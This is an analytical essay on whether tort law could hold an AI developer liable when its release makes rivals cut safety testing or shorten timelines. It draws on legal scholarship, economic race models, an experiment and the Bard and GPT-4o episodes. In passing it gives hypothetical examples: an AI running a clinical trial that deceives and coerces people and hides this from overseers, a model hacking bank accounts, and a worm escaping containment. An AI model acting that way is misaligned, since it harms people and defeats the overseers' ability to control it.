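# Attributing risk to an AI developer whose release speeds up its competitors

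## What it means to charge a developer for speeding up its rivals

Companies that build advanced AI compete closely, so when one releases a stronger model, the others have a reason to hurry. They may test their own models less, and the industry may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it otherwise would. If that makes a catastrophe more likely, does the company that released first owe anything for the added risk? In the United States this is mostly a question of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. Because new legislation has come slowly, at least at the federal level, lawsuits are one of the main ways to get redress in the near term, as Axios' *Making companies liable could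 rein in runaway AI* (2026) pointed out.

Suppose Firm A releases a model while Firm B has a similar one nearly ready. B had planned to test its model for six months, but after A's release it tests for two months and then releases. Firm A is the first developer, the company accused of speeding up the others. Firm B is a rival, a competing developer that makes its own decision about how to respond to the release. Much of the legal difficulty arises because nobody at A told B to do anything. The acceleration effect is the change in rivals' speed or care that would not have happened without the release. It is measured against what B would otherwise have done, which may differ from what B planned. If B's investors would have forced a release after three months anyway, A's release shortened B's testing by only one month, not four.

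The acceleration effect can take two forms. One is corner-cutting, where a rival reduces its testing or safeguards to release sooner. The danger then comes from a single product. If the rival's model later injures someone, there is a victim and a list of the tests the rival dropped, and engineers can testify on whether one of those tests would have caught the fault.

The other is timeline shortening, the earlier arrival of dangerous capabilities across the industry, which leaves less time for safety work. B's early release brings in revenue sooner, B starts on its next model sooner, and Firms C and D now face two strong competitors instead of the one they expected. Suppose that, as a result, an AI system able to help design a pandemic virus arrives in May instead of September. Even if every product along the way had all the testing its maker planned, the people working on safeguards would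 have four months less to finish them.

Shortening the timeline to dangerous capabilities and weakening safety testing can each happen without the other. B could hire three times as many testers, finish the whole six-month testing programme in two months, and release a model exactly as safe as it had planned. That would shorten the timeline without weakening the testing. Or B could rush out a badly tested model that is weaker than A's, which would do little to bring dangerous capabilities closer.

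Harm from A's own model is a separate matter and much easier for lawyers to handle. Van der Merwe and colleagues give three examples: a computer worm that a model wrote during testing escapes the company's containment, a model told to make money hacks into bank accounts, and a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without proper safeguards. In all three, the injury can be traced to the developer's own system. But when B's model hurts someone, the injury can't be traced to A's model, which the victim never touched and which may be flawless. The complaint against A is that its release changed what B did.

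### The legal terms

Most injury cases are about negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Liability for AI Harms* that the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the factual and the proximate cause of actual harm. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, which could in principle include people hurt by B's model.

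Breach is harder to show, because courts look at it narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) explains that when a driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all. This is a problem for anyone suing Firm A over acceleration, because objecting that A released, or that it released in March when it could have waited until September, looks a lot like objecting that the driver took the trip.

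Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In Weil's examples from *Your AI Breaks It?*, the owner of a pet tiger that bites off someone's hand must pay however careful they were, as must a blaster whose dynamite sends rubble into a passer-by. Courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even with reasonable care. Weil would include training and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are generally hesitant to expand the category and typically don't hold makers strictly liable for dangerous objects no longer in their possession. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that negligence is a better foundation,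 partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. That would tend to help Firm A, since a release that speeds up competitors also gets useful products to people sooner.

Even if Weil won that argument, the plaintiff suing A would still have to show that A caused the harm. Strict liability can be very broad without covering harm caused by speeding up a rival, as in a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that its model causes, even if the model acted on its own, and would make every developer in the "chain of development" liable for all of that harm. A would be in that chain if B had built its product on top of A's model, but would seem to be outside it if B had only rushed in response to A's announcement.

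A factual cause is conduct without which the harm, or the added risk, would not have occurred. Suppose B's model handles drug orders at a hospital and gets a dose wrong, injuring a patient. A's release is a factual cause of that injury only if, without it, B would have tested for longer and caught the fault. If B's six-month plan included no test of drug orders, the patient has no case against A, even if A's release made B rush.

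The factual causes of a harm go back indefinitely and could include, for example, whoever lent Firm A its first million dollars, so courts have to limit which factually caused harms a defendant must answer for. This limit is called scope of liability or, by its older and more common name, proximate cause. It depends heavily on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is "somewhat nebulous and pliable" in practice, and that judges sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. An expert witness should therefore be aware that a plaintiff can have excellent evidence that A foresaw B's reaction and still lose on fairness grounds.

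An intervening act is someone else's conduct that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, such as B's decision to release after two months. Many intervening acts do not affect the earlier actor's liability. One that ends it is called a superseding cause, and courts in different states may well draw the line in different places. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse of a product relieves the maker of liability if the maker could not have foreseen the misuse. But B made a business decision about its own product rather than misusing A's, so the misuse cases are at best an analogy.

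Compensatory damages repay the plaintiff's actual loss. Punitive damages are added to that, and one of their main purposes is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. Under current law they require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to the compensatory award. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil explains that judges decide whether a duty exists and whether punitive damages are available, while juries decide whether the defendant breached the duty and the amount of damages, usually after hearing experts from both sides.

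### Two ways into court

In the more obvious kind of lawsuit, B's model injures someone and that person sues A. The hospital patient would normally sue B first, since B made the product and skipped the tests. But B may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it would owe and so is not fully deterred by them. Some states have joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any one liable company and leaves that company to recover the others' shares. In those states, a patient who could show that A was also liable could collect the full award from A. The loss is fairly easy to establish in such a case, because the patient has medical bills and lost wages. Almost everything depends on whether A's release really caused B to act as it did, and whether B's own choice relieves A of liability.

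The other kind begins when A's model causes a near miss, a limited, compensable harm that could have been part of a catastrophe. The injured person sues A, proves the case in the ordinary way, and then asks for punitive damages that cover the catastrophe A risked. The new step is to argue that A's release made the world more dangerous both through A's own model and through what it drove B to do, and that the award should include both.

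This second kind of case is probably the only one in which a court would put a monetary value on timeline shortening. Nobody can show that an injury happened because dangerous capabilities arrived four months early, at least until there is a catastrophe, and a big enough catastrophe may leave no courts to hear the claim.

### Weil's proposal and his exception for races

The idea of charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen comes from Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no damages award for it could be paid or enforced. Insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, as he understood it in 2024, and a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has paid for the harm. The threat of compensatory damages therefore does too little to make a developer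 careful about the worst outcomes. In near-miss cases, Weil would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the uninsurable risk the defendant took. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Courts or legislatures would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would pair the change with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

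*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's follow-up to the paper, says the goal is for AI companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Read literally, that seems to include any harm Firm A expects its release to cause through its effect on Firm B.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, writes that some contributions to risk are "too attenuated to trigger liability claims", and gives the example of a race between AI labs. A developer at or near the frontier publishes information about its model and how the model was trained. Lagging labs use the information to catch up, and the leading labs respond to the pressure by speeding up and taking less care. Weil accepts that this could happen but says that using liability against the lab that published would not be "appropriate or feasible". In another version of the example,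 Meta publishes its Llama 4 model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI feels the pressure and releases something harmful. Weil says "it's just not plausible to hold Meta liable for that", and he classes this as a case where there is clearly no proximate cause. His objection is therefore about scope of liability, and it would stand even if everyone agreed that Meta's release was a factual cause.

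Weil's point deserves a good deal of weight, because he calls himself "probably as optimistic as anyone" about what liability can do for AI governance and so is not looking for reasons to excuse developers. But he gives it only a few sentences in each piece, and his examples differ slightly from the case of Firm A and Firm B.

In Weil's examples, harm occurs only after the laggards learn from the information and catch up, and the leaders then react to them. When A releases a frontier model, B reacts to A directly, so only one company's decision stands between the release and the harm, compared with at least two in Weil's examples. The motive also differs. A lab that publishes its methods gives something away, and any pressure on the leaders is a side effect. A company that releases the strongest model on the market is trying to win customers from its competitors, and its success is what puts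 pressure on B. It would be hard for A to claim that it never considered B's reaction.

That makes the frontier release a stronger case than Weil's, but not obviously a strong one. B still decided for itself to drop four months of testing. And companies normally try to beat competitors with a better product, so a court that held A liable would have to explain why the same rule doesn't apply to carmakers. The plaintiff's position improves if A was itself careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices "might have a contagion effect", weakening the others' incentives to be responsible. The plaintiff can at least point to an ordinary breach of duty if A skipped its own testing in order to be first, but not if A tested thoroughly and B panicked anyway.

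A plaintiff probably could not get around Weil's objection by suing over a near miss instead, at least within his framework. He describes the punitive award as imposing early the liability that a company would face for a catastrophe if anyone could collect. If A would owe nothing for a catastrophe that B's model caused, because B's decision lies outside the scope of A's liability, then there is no liability to impose early. Weil also wants punitive damages to be larger when the precautions that would have prevented the actual injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Fixing the fault in the clinical-trial system makes A's model safer but does not slow B down unless A delays its release to make the fix. So near misses are relevant to acceleration only if A could have avoided them by waiting.

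Weil's 2025 article restates his case for liability. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard that February with the same three parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risk. Neither mentions races between developers. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026) calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A plaintiff suing Firm A would still have to answer what Weil wrote about races in 2024.

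### The findings a decision-maker needs

A judge, jury or legislator who wants to charge Firm A with some of the risk that came through Firm B needs an answer to each of these, in this order:

1. Did B respond to A's release at all, or would it have released after two months anyway?
2. How large was the response, in months or in tests dropped, and how much of it came from A's release as opposed to everything else happening in the industry?
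3. Was B's own decision a superseding cause, so that A owes nothing even though its release was a factual cause?
4. What did A have to foresee about B's reaction, and is foreseeing it enough to make A liable?
5. What sum of money does the added risk come to? For the hospital patient this is the patient's loss. For timeline shortening it requires the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard of catastrophe removed by one more month of delay.
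6. How should that sum be divided among A, B and any other developers whose releases added to the same risk?

If the answer to the first question is that B would have done the same thing anyway, the case against A fails and the other questions don't matter. A judge has to answer the third and fourth questions using precedents from other industries, while a legislature can decide in advance by statute whether a rival's decision ends the first developer's liability.

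## How rivals respond in economic models and in an experiment

An expert witness who testifies that competition makes AI developers faster and less careful will probably rely on one of a handful of economic models. These models cannot establish that Firm B reacted to a particular release by Firm A. Most of them predict that firms in a race take more risk than they would if they could agree on a pace. A plaintiff suing Firm A needs the more specific prediction that when one firm speeds up, the others respond by speeding up or taking less care. Whether a model predicts this depends on how big the prize is, how many firms are competing and how dangerous the technology already is.

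### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

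That matters here because a release shows B how good A's model is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reached a more mixed conclusion. In their model, competitors who can see each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. On balance, public information makes the race less risky, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead largely determines who wins. So B may well ease off if A's release reveals that B is two years behind. But if B has a similar model nearly ready, the economic model predicts the worst corner-cutting.

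*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the outcome is more dangerous.

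According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three economists work, the model implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This is the result closest to the case against Firm A, because if the reverse also holds, a firm that speeds up makes its competitors speed up, which is what the plaintiff wants to prove.

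Another result is less helpful to the plaintiff. Once the market is big enough, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In that case, B races because other firms do, and if Firms C and D would have raced anyway, B would probably have raced without A.

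The Chicago model also separates the two forms of the acceleration effect. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. With few competitors, the extra money may make development safer because firms spend some of it on safety. Suppose A's release convinces investors that AI will soon be enormously profitable, and they invest heavily in B. B would get faster and might also get more careful, in which case timelines would shorten without corner-cutting.

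Whether more competitors mean more danger depends on the model. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. Polborn also helped develop the Chicago model, so the difference comes from the set-up rather than from opposing schools of thought. In the earlier model, every player ends up equally reckless, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of recklessness can last. A plaintiff relying on it would probably have to show that A was the most reckless developer in the industry, because a developer that was fast but not the most reckless wouldn't change the outcome.

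### When a firm stops only if its rival stops

In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and the Chicago economists, each firm chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead model two firms over time. Each firm develops its technology at the same constant speed until it chooses to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

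Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profits from a little more development against the risk of losing everything. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise B's profits by 5 percent and carry a 3 percent risk of disaster. B continues even if A has already stopped. If the technology becomes more dangerous and the month carries an 8 percent risk, B would like to stop, but only if A stops too. If A continues, the risk remains whatever B does, so B would only lose profits by stopping.

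This distinction matters for factual cause. In the 3 percent case, B would carry on whatever A did, so A can't be blamed for B's decision. In the 8 percent case, B carries on only because A does. The acceleration claim is therefore strongest when the technology was already so dangerous that B would have preferred to stop, though B may be reluctant to admit this in a deposition.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which the risk overtakes the gain from developing a bit further while the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop as well. Fudenberg and Koh call this point $\tau^R$. They also prove that the frontier always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In one of their illustrations, development raises a firm's profits at a rate $\beta$ even if its market share stays the same,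 $\gamma$ measures how sharply market share depends on having better technology than the rival, and the risk starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at a rate $k$. Then

$$\tau^R = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0}.$$

The paper's parameter values include $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $k = 0.4$. With these values, development stops at about 1.0 on the model's time scale if market share doesn't depend on technology at all ($\gamma = 0$), and somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 if $\gamma = 1$. Rivalry over market share therefore advances the technological frontier considerably, but the theory gives a wide range for how far.

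A firm may not see immediately that its rival has stopped. Suppose B finds out only after a random delay that A has stopped. While A waits for B to notice, A loses ground and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, it can be an equilibrium for both firms to keep going until disaster strikes, meaning that neither would gain by stopping alone. In one numerical example, though, the average delay has to be 15 times the expected time until disaster, so only extremely poor monitoring produces this result. With fast monitoring, both firms stop, but somewhat late, because each would rather the other stopped first.

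Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a company that would never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are reasonable. At intermediate levels of trust, there are equilibria in which the firms stop at once and others in which they race forever. If trust is high, two reasonable firms are unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that can quickly check whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has checked.

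If distrust is the problem, the harm in A's release may come mainly from what B learns about A. If A had said it would wait for further testing and then released anyway, B would have good reason to think that A never stops. B would learn less from the same release if A had promised nothing.

A defendant's expert would certainly bring up two features of the model in *Racing to Ruin*. Both firms always develop at the same speed, so A's release can lead B to continue for longer but can't make B work faster. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the percentage gain a firm gets from improving its own technology doesn't shrink when its rival's technology improves. This assumption is reasonable, but it is quite close to what the plaintiff is trying to prove.

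Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms change speed and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only when the most capable model is ahead of it. Firms race if the risk is low, can keep to a safe pace without government enforcement if it is high, and may do either at intermediate levels. When they are keeping to a safe pace, a firm that falls behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause. So a release that puts A clearly ahead makes B speed up, even when the two are otherwise cooperating.

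But in this model, B's extra speed adds no risk until B passes A, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI system in existence. The experts on each side would therefore have to argue about whether a lagging rival's speed matters. It matters more if each company can cause its own catastrophe, for instance by losing control of a kind of system that a more careful competitor had handled safely.

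Fudenberg and Koh show that cooperation is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A court that made A pay for releasing might therefore make cooperation harder by encouraging A to keep developing quietly instead.

### Gan's race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the timeline more fully than the other models do. In its model, three labs each devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and decide how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Because the safety share is fixed, the model covers timeline shortening but not corner-cutting. Its "takeoff period" begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period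 lasts 18 months if all three labs use half their computing power to improve capabilities.

Every lab's work creates a risk of catastrophe. At any moment the hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe would occur, is

$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot F]\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is how capable the models are. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having models that capable in use, which accumulates every month. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is larger when capability rises quickly. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. In the baseline, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

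If the labs go slower, they therefore reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they are exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. The value of a month, $V$, is the hazard that one more month of delay removes. Gan's formula for it is $V = H'(x)/\tau(x)$, where $x$ is the share of computing power spent on capabilities, $H'(x)$ is the hazard added by a small increase in that share, and $\tau(x)$ is the number of months that the increase saves.

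When the three labs are racing, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, which means that a month of delay by all three lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Gan's baseline has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so the delay lowers that chance to about 73 percent. The reduction is roughly 2 percentage points, though a jury could easily mistake it for 8.3. If only Firm B takes a month longer, the reduction is about 0.7 of a point.

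A month of delay can also increase the risk. If the labs learned nothing about safety in the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor labs following a common rule would slow down. In that case, A's release would have reduced the risk by getting the industry through the dangerous period faster. A plaintiff who wants to hold A responsible for a lost month therefore has to show that somebody would have used it to improve safety.

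The labs care about a commercial prize as well as the risk, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it. In the baseline, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. A lab a year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. This advantage is enough to make the labs race, though it is far from winner-take-all.

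How much hazard does a month of delay have to remove before a lab will accept it? Gan calls this amount the hurdle and calculates it for three situations. If a common rule sets the same pace for all the labs, delay costs them only the interest on later profits, which Gan puts at 3 percent a year or 0.25 percent a month. The prize doesn't affect this hurdle because one of the labs will win it anyway. If each lab chooses for itself but speed doesn't help it win the prize, the hurdle is 0.75 percent. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, so the value of a month has to be three times as large to justify the same cost. When speed does help win the prize, the hurdle rises by another 7.5 percentage points to about 8.3 percent. Writing $N$ for the number of labs, $r$ for the monthly interest rate, $\kappa$ for how strongly a head start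 affects the odds and $\pi$ for the prize's share of the industry's value, the racing hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3(0.0025) + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.083.$$

| Situation in Gan's baseline | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
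| Separate choices, speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The last row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, and chose a value of $\kappa$ that would make them do so. The 8.3 percent figure is the incentive labs would need to race that hard while facing that much danger. It isn't evidence that any real lab faces such an incentive, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

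The figures also depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the value of a month falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The effect on the probability of catastrophe changes much less. A month of delay by all three labs lowers it by about 1.3 points, compared with about 2 in the baseline. If the full-speed chance is 10 percent, the value of a month is 0.63 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5 to 10 percent for the overall chance of catastrophe, but this is not quite the same quantity, since Gan's figure assumes that the labs go at full speed.

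### What happens when one lab slows down

The acceleration effect in Gan's model can be found by comparing a race in which A goes at full speed with one in which it holds back. Gan slows one of the three labs to the pace that a common rule would set, at which it does almost no work on capabilities. The other two then cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

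Even that reduction comes mostly from the first lab, which had almost stopped creating hazard of its own. Gan's formula for adding up the labs' hazards implies that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the two rivals had not reacted at all. Their reaction accounts for the remaining 4 points or so. Putting 35 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates gives 20 months, so each rival responds to the first lab's delay of more than four years by arriving only two months later than it would have.

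The rivals hardly react when A's restraint is less drastic. If A spends 10 percent of its computing power on capabilities, it finishes about ten months later. Its rivals cut their share from 50 to 46 percent and finish about two weeks later. So in the baseline, A's own speed accounts for much more risk than A's effect on B and C. If Gan's numbers were roughly right, a plaintiff would do better to focus on the danger from A's own model.

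The direction of the reaction isn't guaranteed either. Suppose the three labs are level and A slows down slightly, which improves B's chance of winning the prize. B now has a reason to speed up, because its chance is closer to even and a little extra speed helps most in a close contest. But B also has a reason to slow down, because it expects to be richer, which makes a further gain less attractive next to the risk of losing everything. The reason to slow down is the stronger one when the prize is large, and the weaker one when it is small. By the same logic, if A speeds up slightly, its rivals speed up when the prize is large and slow down when it is small.

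In Gan's model, rivals follow a lab that speeds up if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, where $N$ is the number of labs. With two labs the threshold is zero, so any prize makes the rival follow. With three labs the prize must be more than three times what a lab keeps, and with five it must be more than 15 times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times that value, so a small change by one lab has no first-order effect on the others. An expert who says that economic theory predicts that rivals will match a faster competitor should therefore expect to be asked how many competitors there are, what the prize is worth and how much a company would still be worth if it came second.

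The number of labs also affects the pace of the race. With the prize and $\kappa$ unchanged, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four, and the share of computing power spent on capabilities rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent. A company that enters the race may therefore speed up the others more than an existing one that releases a better model, at least if the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, as Gan assumes here. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, adding labs can lead each one to do less research, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

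Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that openness by itself makes competitors rush, which bears on Weil's example of a lab that publishes its methods. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan doesn't model a single lab that publishes while the others keep quiet, which is closer to Weil's case. Real publication also comes with a delay, leaves some research secret and reaches foreign competitors.

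Each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot change its plans after a competitor releases something. "Response" means that the labs would have settled on different plans if one of them had planned differently. That is a poor description of B cutting its testing from six months to two, though it might describe how companies set annual budgets.

### An experiment with human players

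People don't always do what game theory predicts, so it is useful to observe them in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who got furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, or the players got 50 each if they tied.

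Playing unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. Someone in the 60 percent version who played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players could see their opponent's previous choice, winnings, accumulated risk and position in the race.

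Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held up. People played safe practically as often in the 60 percent version as in the 90 percent version. The researchers later added a 10 percent version, in which people played unsafe somewhat more often (one of the paper's captions gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake).

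After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses, which produced the findings that bear on Firm A. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. In a simple version, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe in the previous round. In the fullest versions, the odds for an evenly placed player who had just played safe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent. Since the extra 1.4 units didn't depend on the opponent's choice, any copying must have come from competition for the 100 units or from an urge to reciprocate.

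This is the best experimental support for the idea that one competitor's risk-taking encourages another's, but it is weaker than it looks. In the preregistered type of analysis, the association was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The opponents' choices were also not randomly assigned. Both players' choices depended on what had happened between them earlier in the race, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from players reacting to the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations, not causal effects.

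The evidence on falling behind is even weaker, although the paper's title mentions it. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to play unsafe next, but this was statistically significant only in the regression that also controlled for first-round choices, and only barely (p = 0.048). In the same regression, among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, those who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. In the simpler regression without these interactions, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. A defendant's expert could reasonably tell a jury that the experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people careless.

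The players also differed greatly from AI companies. They were individuals, about 44 percent of them from South Africa, who played for small sums and risked only their own winnings. A company has a board, engineers who may object, customers, insurers and a reputation to lose. When B shortens its testing, it puts other people at risk, which might make it more careful, or less careful if it expects not to pay for the harm. The players also knew exactly what their opponent had just done, whereas B can see that A has released a model but usually can't see how much testing A skipped.

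Players also couldn't speed up while staying just as safe, which B could do by hiring more testers, so the experiment can't distinguish cutting corners on safety from simply working faster. And it had no comparison group that developed the technology alone, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

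## What AI companies have done when a rival released first

A court deciding whether Firm B reacted to Firm A would ideally have evidence that B moved a launch date and cut planned testing because of a particular release by A. No public episode shows all of this with evidence a court could simply accept, though a few come fairly close.

An email that someone at B wrote in the week the plans changed is stronger evidence than an executive's explanation a year later, and either is stronger than a newspaper's account of what unnamed employees said. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, only sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, so it isn't evidence.

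### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

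There is also some evidence that Google reviewed Bard less carefully. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that Google had created a fast track for reviewing AI products and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation in which staff concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

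Google's decision to release Bard is probably the clearest public example of an acceleration effect. Google had chosen not to release such a product, but changed its mind within weeks of a competitor releasing one. Nothing else that happened that winter seems likely to explain the change. But nobody outside Google knows how long it would otherwise have waited, because it had not published a launch date. The best-known fault in the rushed product was a false statement about a telescope, which appeared in Bard's own advertisement and embarrassed Google but injured nobody.

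### The allegation about GPT-4o

If the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* are right, the roles were reversed eighteen months later. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman allegedly moved the launch up to 13 May. To meet that date, they say, OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI did this because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

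If the Raines prove all this, they will have shown that OpenAI moved its release date and reduced testing because of a named rival, Google. But OpenAI released first, in response to a Google launch that it expected, so Google counts as the first developer only because its plans prompted the change. An expert who looked for changes in OpenAI's behaviour after Google's event would miss the effect.

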